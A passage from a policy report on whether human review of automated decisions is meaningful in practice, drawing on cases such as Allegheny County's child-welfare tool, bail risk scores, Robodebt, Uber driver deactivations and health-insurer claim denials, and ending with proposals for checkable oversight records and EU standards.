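The Allegheny finding is better evidence than an override rate because it shows that staff disagreed more often when the score was wrong. Unlike the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the staff also had information that the model did not use, above all what the caller had told them. However, the Allegheny researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the properly calculated one. Even a properly calculated score can be a bad guide to whether a child is in danger, so the study does not show how many children the staff protected.

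Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later examined whether the same staff reduced racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, they analysed four years of decisions. They estimated that if the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

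The county called this comparison hypothetical because the algorithm has never made these decisions alone. The researchers had to assume a cut-off above which the algorithm would have ordered an investigation. After the county sent them updated data, they repeated the analysis and reached the same main conclusion.

Other researchers have compared Allegheny's decisions before and after the tool was introduced. In an evaluation for the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) found a moderate improvement in identifying children who needed help, and no large or consistent differences in the tool's effects across racial groups. In a working paper, Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan found that racial disparities in some later decisions narrowed after the tool was introduced, and attributed this partly to the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan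 helped to develop the tool, so they have a stake in the result.

These findings can all be true because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compare the staff's decisions with what would happen if the county kept the algorithm and removed the staff. The before-and-after studies measure what changed when the county gave the algorithm to staff who had worked without it. Staff could reduce the disparity that the algorithm alone would create, while the algorithm also made their own decisions more consistent. Evidence that staff corrected the algorithm therefore does not show that adopting it made the county fairer.

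*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a field experiment in another child-protection agency that measured harm to children more directly. The experiment randomised whether staff could see an algorithm's risk score when they discussed a report. Children suffered fewer injuries that led to hospital treatment when staff could see the score. The improvement did not come from staff simply investigating the children with the highest scores, so measuring how closely staff followed the algorithm would not have revealed it.

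### Judges with risk scores

Courts in several American states give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges can ignore the score and have more independence than benefits officers or prison employees, so researchers see them disagree with it more often. It is hard to tell whether this disagreement helps, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Portela and colleagues point out that studies of real courts also have difficulty separating the effect of a score from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

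A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the second problem by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge received a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on the defendant's age and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed 1,891 cases and found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

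In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the trial to compare the score alone, judges alone and judges who saw the score. They classified a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone without bail who then offended. They could not classify every decision, but the cases with and without a score were alike on average, so they could estimate the difference in errors between the two groups. Judges with the score were no more accurate than judges without it. The score alone did worse than the judges, in part because it recommended cash bail too often.

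In this trial, the judges did best, and adding the score made little difference. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, a person and an algorithm together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. One possible reason for the difference is that the judges knew things about the case that the formula did not include. The trial covers only one county and one formula, and a more accurate score could have changed the result.

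A risk score may change decisions little even when the law gives it more weight. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment and made release without a money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override the default. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Megan Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly, although supporters of the law had hoped they would fall.

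The overrides in Kentucky also differed by race. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. A statewide override rate would not show this difference. Discretion to override seems to have increased a racial disparity in Kentucky, though it apparently reduced one in Allegheny.

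Virginia introduced risk scores for the sentencing of some convicted offenders in the early 2000s. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no solid evidence that reoffending fell as a result. Judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their scores implied, although young people are more likely to reoffend.

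Whether these judges made mistakes depends on the purpose of sentencing. If the only aim is to prevent crime, leniency towards a high-risk 19-year-old is probably an error. But many people think young people are less to blame for what they do, and the algorithm did not account for blame. A study that counts reoffending will record such an override as a failure, even if the judge saw the risk and accepted it for a good reason.

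Judges also vary widely around the average. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it, apparently because they made better use of information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic details. An agency whose staff vary this much would gain more from learning who overrides well than from encouraging everyone to override more or less often.

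### Referrals of requests for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to refer suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances to employees. This offers an unusual chance to compare a program's choices with people's later decisions. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reports that employees rejected about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. This saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per rejection. The figures do not include how many flagged requests employees approved, so outsiders cannot calculate how often employees overrode the model.

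In the department's fairness analysis, the model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals. However, employees were equally likely to reject referred requests from either group.

The employees passed the disparity on rather than removing it. Suppose UK nationals and non-UK nationals each make 10,000 requests, the model refers 1% of the first group's and 2% of the second group's, and employees reject 30% of referrals from each group.

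| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referred to an employee | 100 | 200 |
| Rejected | 30 | 60 |
| Approved after a delay | 70 | 140 |

In this invented example, a non-UK national is twice as likely as a UK national to have a request rejected and twice as likely to wait for an employee to approve a valid one. To reduce the gap in rejections, employees would have to reject a smaller share of the referrals from non-UK nationals.

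Equal rejection rates suggest that, by the employees' standard, referrals of non-UK nationals were as well founded as other referrals. The model may have detected a real difference in fraud rates. But the employees could also share the model's bias, for instance if they expect more documents from people who have lived abroad. The analysis cannot show which explanation is right, because its only measure of fraud is the employees' decisions.

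The results for age look more like employees correcting the model. The model was more likely to refer applicants aged 35 and over, but employees were less likely to reject them once referred, which reduced the disparity in final decisions. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

Even an employee who judged every case correctly could not undo the delay caused by the review. People ask for an advance because they need money before their first regular payment, and someone with a valid request may miss a rent payment while waiting for an employee to approve it. The extra checks also take applicants' time, and some people may give up. Employees also cannot correct cases that the model never sends them, including any fraud by people who do not fit its pattern.

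Figures for another part of the department show how large this first-stage effect can be. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a study of freedom-of-information requests, cites a parliamentary answer about the Risk Review Team, which checks claims flagged by data matching. The department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them, about 4%. Most of the suspensions may have been correct, but some claims may still have been waiting for review, and some claimants may not have managed to respond. The review restored the 7,221 claims only after their payments had stopped.

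The fairness analysis also covers few characteristics. Age was the only legally protected characteristic for which the department had enough data to measure disparities fully. Currie and Spring report that an earlier internal analysis had found bias relating to age, disability, marital status and nationality. Amnesty International told MPs that the design of the department's data systems made it impossible to test for bias by race or gender. If so, nobody can tell whether employees correct such bias or add to it.

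### Fraud findings with and without a reviewer in Michigan

Data from Michigan's unemployment agency allow a rare comparison of decisions made with and without human involvement in the same system. Of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone, 93% were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a person took part. If the two groups of cases were alike, human involvement would have prevented 49 false accusations in every 100 findings.

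But nobody assigned the cases at random. A case may have been more likely to reach an employee if the claimant answered the agency's questionnaire. Innocent claimants who answered could clear themselves before the agency made any finding, so a higher share of the findings with human involvement would be real fraud. The error rate would then be lower even if the employee only read the answer. If that is what happened, the safeguard was the claimant's chance to respond, and an employee who reviewed cases without hearing from claimants would help much less.

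The figures also cover only people whom the agency accused, so they show how many accusations were wrong but not how many correct suspicions the reviewers dismissed or how many false ones they stopped. A fairer test would send a random half of flagged cases to a reviewer and have independent auditors check the results without knowing which cases had been reviewed. During the test, the agency would have to withhold any penalties in the other half to avoid knowingly punishing people without a check.

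### What a low override rate can mean

These cases suggest at least four explanations for a low override rate. The program may be accurate, reviewers may accept its outputs without checking, a rule or a manager may prevent reviewers from changing the outputs, or reviewers may change the program's inputs instead. More than one explanation can apply at once. Polish advisers, for example, faced obstacles to overriding the program and also worked around it.

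| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The program is accurate | Independent reviewers who decide a random sample of approved cases without seeing the output find few errors |
| Reviewers are passive | The same check finds many errors, and logs show unopened files or very short reading times |
| Overrides are forbidden or costly | Changes go in only one direction, or increase after the office drops a requirement to justify them |
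| Reviewers alter the inputs | Logs show edited answers and repeated scoring, or advisers enter similar cases differently |

Suppose the benefits office's officers override 2% of refusals. The manager could take 200 refusals that the officers approved and give the complete files to experienced staff who have not seen the program's output. If the program is nearly always right, these staff might disagree with two or three of the refusals. If they disagree with 16, about 8% of the approved refusals are probably wrong, and the low override rate does not show that the program is accurate. The manager would then need the reading times and confidential interviews to find out whether the officers missed the errors or noticed them and kept quiet.

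Comparing officers' override rates can also reveal mistakes in their reviews. If the office distributes files at random, each officer receives roughly the same share of wrong outputs. When one officer overrides 6% of outputs over a year and another overrides none, the program's accuracy cannot explain the difference. At least one officer must be changing correct outputs or leaving wrong ones alone, and a check of both officers' files would show which.

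The most convincing test of human oversight compares what reviewers do when the output is right with what they do when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County made this comparison possible. The researchers needed both the scores that staff saw and the data to calculate the correct ones, so an agency that saves only the final decision cannot repeat their analysis, even after a similar software fault.

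## Cases where oversight on paper was compared with practice

Outsiders rarely get the logs needed to judge how carefully staff review a system's outputs. Occasionally a lawsuit, an inquiry or a disclosed document lets them compare what an organisation says about its reviewers with what those reviewers could do and, sometimes, what they did. This has happened with immigration enforcement in Britain, welfare debts in Australia, the dismissal of Uber drivers, and health insurance in the United States.

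### The Home Office's immigration tools

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its caseworkers should deal with and what action to take. The tool applies predefined "business rules" to people liable to detention and removal. Its recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure and the denial of services.

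A second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), is for migrants the Home Office tracks by GPS. Officials review every three months whether the tracking is still appropriate. The tool recommends either keeping a person's ankle tag or moving them to a "non-fitted device", a tracker that is not fixed to the body. It can also calculate a "harm score", which sets the minimum time a person must wear the ankle tag before moving to the other device.

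The Home Office says an official reviews every IPIC recommendation. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* draws on disclosed documents and evidence from migrants' lawyers. It reports that caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

Both rules make accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. If a written justification takes ten minutes, a caseworker who rejects six of 30 recommendations spends an hour more than one who accepts them all. The time limits matter when evidence arrives late. If a medical letter arrives a week after the decision, the caseworker may still be able to reverse a rejection but not an acceptance, even though accepting the recommendation may lead to someone's detention.

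The Home Office could reasonably argue that written reasons for rejections help it find faulty rules and notice caseworkers who ignore good advice. Reasons for acceptances would also be useful, because a caseworker who had to name the evidence for detaining someone would have to look for it. The department could require a short reason for both, or for a random sample of each, so that neither answer is easier to give.

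Reviewers of GPS tags have less freedom. According to Privacy International, they can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation. The group also objects that no person meaningfully reviews the harm score. If that is right, an official could consider every quarterly recommendation carefully and still not influence the minimum period, which the score has already set.

The reviewers may also lack important facts. An unpublished policy seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail conditions, and the tool uses these periods to assess compliance. A tag can lose contact because its battery has run out or it is faulty. The wearer could explain this only if they knew that the Home Office was counting the gap against them. The Home Office gave tag wearers incomplete and inconsistent information about the tool, and did not tell people subject to IPIC about its part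 in their cases.

These documents are good evidence of how the review was designed, but weaker evidence of its results. They do not show how often caseworkers accept recommendations, how long they spend on each, or how many accepted recommendations are wrong. Privacy International also campaigns against the policy, and it says only that the documents "seemingly reveal" a practice of acceptance with limited oversight. Some caseworkers may read every file and write justifications without complaint. The Home Office could answer many of these questions by publishing acceptance rates and review times.

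The Home Office disclosed nothing about how IPIC works until Privacy International, after a year of requests, complained to the Information Commissioner. The department still withheld specific details, arguing that migrants would use them to "game" the system. That reason may apply to the business rules, but it is hard to see how a migrant could exploit the fact that caseworkers need not explain an acceptance. Privacy International filled some of the gaps with documents from the Public Law Project and two law firms, Duncan Lewis and Wilson.

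On 18 August 2025, the group filed a second complaint with the Commissioner, this time about the use of both tools. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists legal claims that go well beyond human review, including the lack of a clear legal basis, the reuse of data that the Home Office collected for other purposes, and the failure to carry out a separate data protection impact assessment for the tagging tool. The Home Office had relied on its assessment of IPIC instead, although the two tools do different things and give reviewers different choices.

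The complaint argues that the Home Office may be making some decisions solely by automated means, in breach of Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The harm score is probably the best candidate for such a decision. The argument resembles the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be the decision. British courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. The UK's replacement for Article 22 took effect in February 2026, after the complaint, so the Commissioner would have to ask whether human involvement in newer decisions was "meaningful".

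Privacy International asked the Commissioner to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools, or at least to make that use lawful. Its page on the complaint still gave no outcome nine months later, at the end of May 2026. In an earlier, related matter, the regulator and two courts had ruled against the Home Office's policy of tagging migrants. But Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics were threatening the regulator with legal action and accusing it of "ignoring" thousands of complaints. In October, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the immigration tools on trial or in use.

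### Robodebt

Summaries of Australia's Robodebt scheme differ on how much people were involved. According to some, staff formally validated each notice. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, described several versions with different amounts of human checking. In the best-known version, introduced in 2016, the software could calculate a debt without any officer examining the case.

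The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. The tax office usually had only a person's total earnings for a year or a period of employment, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme therefore estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging the total over the period.

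Averaging annual income across fortnights gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$13,000.

Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. They could ask the person for payslips and, if necessary, use legal powers to get records from the employer. Officers sometimes used averaging, but the agency had not relied on it in the same way or on the same scale. The human check was useful mainly because officers obtained information that the tax record did not contain.

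From 2015, officers still handled cases by hand, but a new procedure required the recipient to explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not provide the details, an officer could apply the average. A person therefore took part in each case, which may be the source of the claim about validation. This gave recipients little protection, because the debt would still be wrong if the officer did the division correctly but started from the wrong figure.

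The online version removed even that step for many people. The system sent a letter asking the recipient to check the tax office's figures on a website. If they did not respond, or confirmed the annual total without entering their fortnightly earnings, the software could average the income and calculate the debt. Some letters went to old addresses, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that early letters left out the telephone number of the team that could help. Press reports said the system sent up to 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases officers had previously investigated in a year.

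The official defence was that recipients could correct the figures and ask for a review. Both safeguards existed, but they made the person accused of owing money responsible for finding the error. Many would have had to obtain payslips from years earlier, sometimes from employers that no longer existed.

Independent review could work for individuals who appealed. From 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned debts because an income average alone did not prove that a debt existed. The same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other people, but the government kept averaging and did not challenge the rulings in a higher forum. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

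The scheme, which the Royal Commission called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", ended through litigation. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, based on averaging, was not valid. In May 2020, it announced that it would refund about A$721 million for 470,000 debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

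Robodebt is a poor example of automation bias because the online version often had no human reviewer, and officers in the manual version followed a procedure their managers had approved. More attentive officers could have prevented many wrong debts only if they had been allowed to insist on payslips.

### Uber's deactivation of drivers

Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as manipulating the app to collect fees. The company told the Dutch courts that specialist staff then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. A group of drivers from Britain and Portugal, supported by a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

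Uber's procedure was strong on paper because it combined an approval gate with a second reviewer, which is more than most public bodies promise. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, holding that Uber had not shown that human involvement in removing drivers' accounts was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not given enough information about what its reviewers knew or how qualified they were, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side before they lost their accounts. Uber maintained that its processes included meaningful human review and said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised them.

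The two courts differed mainly over how much evidence a company must provide. Under the appeal ruling, a company cannot satisfy Article 22 merely by describing a procedure. Colorado has since taken a similar approach with its presumption. The appeal judges did not watch the staff at work and had no error rate or log of review times, so their ruling does not establish that Uber's reviewers approved every flag without thinking.

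The failure to hear the drivers may have mattered more than the number of reviewers. A driver who cancelled several trips in one evening might have been collecting cancellation fees, or might have had a faulty phone. Even two careful employees cannot tell which from the trip data alone, so the second reviewer adds little if neither asks the driver.

The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers more information about the automated decisions. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied properly with the order for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers had needed more than two years of litigation to find out how Uber had decided that they were frauds.

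### Health insurers and bulk denials

American health insurers generally say that doctors make the decisions to refuse payment for care on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how this worked at Cigna. A program called PxDx compared the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the two did not match Cigna's list, the program passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

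Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the reviews would have taken about 100 hours in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple tool that matched codes for common, low-cost procedures and did not use AI. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from getting care. This last point addresses only part of the criticism, because patients may still have to pay for tests they have already had.

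If a policy excludes a procedure for a given diagnosis, a doctor needs little time to confirm this, and a fast denial may be correct. The figure of 1.2 seconds shows that the doctors did not examine individual circumstances, but it does not show how many denials were wrong. Cigna would still be misdescribing its process if it told patients that a doctor had judged their case.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed.

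A tool called nH Predict estimates how long someone will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of the patients' own doctors. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff plan care with families and providers, and says it bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. If that is accurate, the tool could have determined many results even though a doctor signed every denial, because case managers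 with such targets had little reason to argue that a patient needed a longer stay.

The most widely repeated figure in this dispute, an error rate of over 90% for nH Predict, is the plaintiffs' allegation. They base it on patients having won more than nine in ten of the appeals they brought, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals, of which at least 180 would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. However, the plaintiffs are right to see such a high success rate as a warning, because it suggests that whoever approved those denials missed something the next reviewer saw.

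Independently of the plaintiffs, a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The rate does not show how many denials were mistaken, and the timing alone does not prove that automation caused the increase.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and the judge reasoned that a court could examine whether the company had kept to this. A statement about human oversight may therefore bind the organisation that makes it, even where no law on automated decisions applies. Like the ruling on Cigna,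 this one decided only which claims could continue, not whether the allegations were true.

Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the patient's individual circumstances. Enforcing this will depend on evidence of what the professional looked at, not just a signature, since Cigna's doctors also signed their denials.

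### Causes that recur

Missing information is the most consistent problem in these cases. Robodebt's manual reviewers often had no payslips, and Uber's staff had not heard from the drivers. The Home Office's reviewers may see a gap in a tag's signal without knowing why it occurred, and Cigna's doctors could sign without opening the patient's file. In each case, someone outside the organisation had the missing facts or could have pointed to them. Asking that person earlier might have improved decisions more than adding another reviewer.

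Time and effort are harder to separate. A Home Office caseworker who has to write a justification only when disagreeing with the tool spends more effort on each disagreement, and a Cigna doctor with thousands of claims in a batch cannot spend ten minutes on each. But the remedies differ, because the Home Office could equalise the effort by changing a form, while Cigna would have needed many more doctors or far fewer denials.

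Targets are hard to see from outside because descriptions of the procedure seldom mention them. UnitedHealth's alleged limit of 1% would have left each doctor's formal authority intact. Robodebt officials were under similar pressure from a higher level, because the government had budgeted for large savings from the scheme and any official who questioned averaging was also questioning those savings.

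Deliberate disregard for the rules may explain part of what happened, particularly among senior Robodebt officials, who had received legal advice in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law. It is a less convincing explanation for the staff, most of whom seem to have responded to on-screen cues, pressure from the queue of cases and encouragement from their managers.

These cases cannot show how common such failures are. They came to light because people were harmed and found lawyers, journalists, a union or a campaign group to pursue the matter for years. An office whose reviewers correct the software's mistakes is unlikely to appear before a court or a royal commission. Nominal review can also go unnoticed for a long time if the people it affects are isolated, or if the errors are in their favour, since someone who is overpaid has little reason to ask whether an official checked the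 calculation.

The evidence in these cases varies in strength. The Royal Commission could compel witnesses and documents, while the Amsterdam judges ruled largely on what Uber had failed to prove. The claims against the Home Office and the insurers come mainly from opponents, leaked records and partial disclosures. The cases still establish that an organisation can truthfully say that a person signed, clicked or could have been asked to review a decision, even when that person had little chance of noticing that the decision was wrong.

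## What a checkable record of oversight would contain

Lawyers and journalists spent years uncovering some facts in these cases that would fit on a single page, such as how long a Cigna doctor spent on each denial, or whether Home Office caseworkers must justify accepting a recommendation. If organisations published such facts every year, outsiders could spot a bad procedure without going to court, and an office with careful reviewers could show that those reviewers make a difference.

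### Three levels of documentation

Existence, workings and performance, the three levels used earlier to compare disclosure rules, differ in what an outsider can check.

| Level | Example from the benefits office | What an outsider can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "An officer can override any refusal." | Whether the job description and the software include an override | Whether officers have the time and information to use it |
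| Workings | "Two officers see the claimant's letters and spend about an hour on each refusal." | Whether staff numbers, hours and caseload add up, and whether officers and claimants describe the same procedure | Whether officers correct more errors than they introduce |
| Performance | "Independent staff rechecked 60 overrides and agreed with 48." | Whether review reduced errors, and whether it is improving | Whether the office counted honestly, unless somebody inspects the logs |

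A description of how the oversight works is useful on its own because readers can work out from it how much time each case gets, even if the office calls its review thorough. Performance figures are hard to interpret without such a description. For example, an officer who spots 36 of 50 planted errors may still not help claimants if the software discards the corrections.

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS defines oversight as "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and as "effective" if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Both definitions depend on results, so an organisation cannot show that it meets either one by describing its procedure.

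### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which appeared in May 2026, gives EU institutions about 40 items for assessing their own oversight. The items most relevant to a record are these:

- Authority: the reviewer's task description explicitly mentions overriding the system, and reviewers can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.
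- Workload: each reviewer has a maximum quota per shift and does no other work while reviewing.
- Measurement: the institution tracks figures such as the error-detection rate and the frequency of overrides, measures how oversight affects the quality of decisions, and reports to management.
- Logs: it records and analyses every override, and audits a sample of all decisions, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable ones.
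- Tests: it regularly inserts artificial errors where this will not harm anyone, and records how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It also tests how well they decide without the system.

The EDPS also wants institutions to look for the root cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat, and to reassess their oversight whenever they update the software. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent intervention to work properly, the institution should fix it before using it.

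An office that followed this checklist carefully would avoid most of the faults described so far. However, the checklist does not cover how reviewers are paid, so an officer's bonus for emptying the queue could go unnoticed. It also sets no thresholds, so an office could document a quota of 300 files per shift and still satisfy it.

The checklist is voluntary. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, not national welfare agencies, and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The EDPS also does not ask institutions to publish their answers. Even if they did, the public would learn from a ticked box only that an institution measures its error-detection rate, not what the rate is.

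A fixed sampling percentage is also a poor rule, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases sampled. Under a 10% rule, an office with 300 decisions would check 30, too few to estimate a 5% error rate with any confidence, while an agency with a million would check 100,000, far more than it needs.

### Staff numbers and time per review

Privacy International, the campaign group behind the complaint about the Home Office, has proposed a register for companies that manage workers by algorithm. In *Maintain a public register of the algorithms used to manage workers*, it asks companies to publish how many full-time posts they devote to human review, how long they expect a review to take, how much authority reviewers have at each stage, and what training reviewers have received.

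These fields are more useful than most in government registers because readers can combine them with the number of cases to work out how much time officers have for each. If the benefits office had 1.5 full-time posts and 2,500 refusals a year, officers would have about an hour for each refusal. With the same staff and 25,000 refusals, they would have six minutes.

Privacy International illustrates the register with an invented system that flags workers for dismissal. Ten trained people review the flags, and they overruled 10% of decisions "from 2021 to 2024". But the entry lists the system as first deployed in October 2023. This is probably a mistake, and readers can catch it only because the entry gives specific dates. The example also leaves out the number of cases and how long each review takes, so readers can't tell whether ten people are enough.

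### Records of what happened

A register entry can be out of date or too optimistic. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organisations to record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the written procedure. They call a process "reviewable" if its records let others assess it from the decision to commission a system to the consequences of the system's decisions.

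The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. A court might ask whether an official considered all the relevant information and ignored anything irrelevant. At the benefits office, an investigator would need to know what the officer's screen showed that day, but not necessarily how the program calculated its score.

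Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. They oppose recording everything because huge logs are expensive, threaten people's privacy and can hide important facts. A claimant may want to know which payroll record led to a refusal, while an auditor may want a year of timestamps. However, this approach largely lets organisations decide what is relevant, and those with the most to hide may choose badly. A fixed list of fields gives them less choice about what to record.

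An accurate log may still lack a fact that an investigator needs. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log can meet part of the EU AI Act's recording duty without showing that human oversight was possible. The report is about AI agents, which choose their own steps as they work, but the argument also applies to simpler systems.

Suppose a log shows that the program proposed a refusal at 10:00, officer 7 approved it at 10:01, and the letter went out at noon. The log would be the same whether officer 7 could have changed the result at any time before noon or the override button did nothing, so no analysis of the log can establish whether the officer could have stopped the refusal.

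In Janssen's terms, a record can be used to answer such a question only if it identifies events by their legal category, for example by marking the 10:01 entry as a human review and not a routine data transfer. It must also include the relation on which the answer depends, which here is what authority the officer had at that moment and how much time there was to use it. Protecting the log against tampering would not help, because the missing facts were never in it.

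The argument is close to a truism, since a record cannot prove what it leaves out. Janssen accepts that it would be trivial if organisations already kept such records, and plans to test it by giving three panels of experts progressively richer records of the same cases. There are no results yet. The two features are necessary but not sufficient, since a record that looks complete can still be false. They help establish facts about particular events, but to answer statistical questions, such as whether review reduces errors, an office has to recheck a sample of decisions.

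### Evidence before adoption

All these records describe a system already in use. Green's two-stage proposal for high-stakes decisions would require government agencies to produce evidence earlier. It would presume that human oversight does not work until an agency shows that it does.

The agency first writes a public justification. It must show that the algorithm does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights, that it is accurate and fair enough for the task, and that the decision does not need more discretion than a program can provide. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency must also show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because this is quick, and then the staff who would do the work. The agency must also plan how to monitor overrides after launch, including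 for racial disparities.

An elected body or the public then decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he proposes a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

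The benefits office could run such an experiment with a few hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Officers would decide some with the program's output and some without. The experiment might show that less human review is better. Green accepts that the algorithm should mostly decide alone where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

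Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, because only the agency can run the tests. But reviewers may do worse in the daily job than in a short experiment, so good results before launch would justify only provisional approval. Politicians may also approve a poor system because they want the savings, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. Green adds that even excellent oversight cannot justify an inherently unjust system, and might make such a system harder to oppose. A good public record might also make it harder to oppose.

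### The delayed European standard

A European standard could settle what providers must document under the AI Act. A high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to draft such standards. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

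In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. A year later, only a standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

The standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is among the unfinished ones. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists an earlier version in which a single part covered all three subjects. The committee has since split them:

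- Part 1, on logging, went out for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.
- Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.
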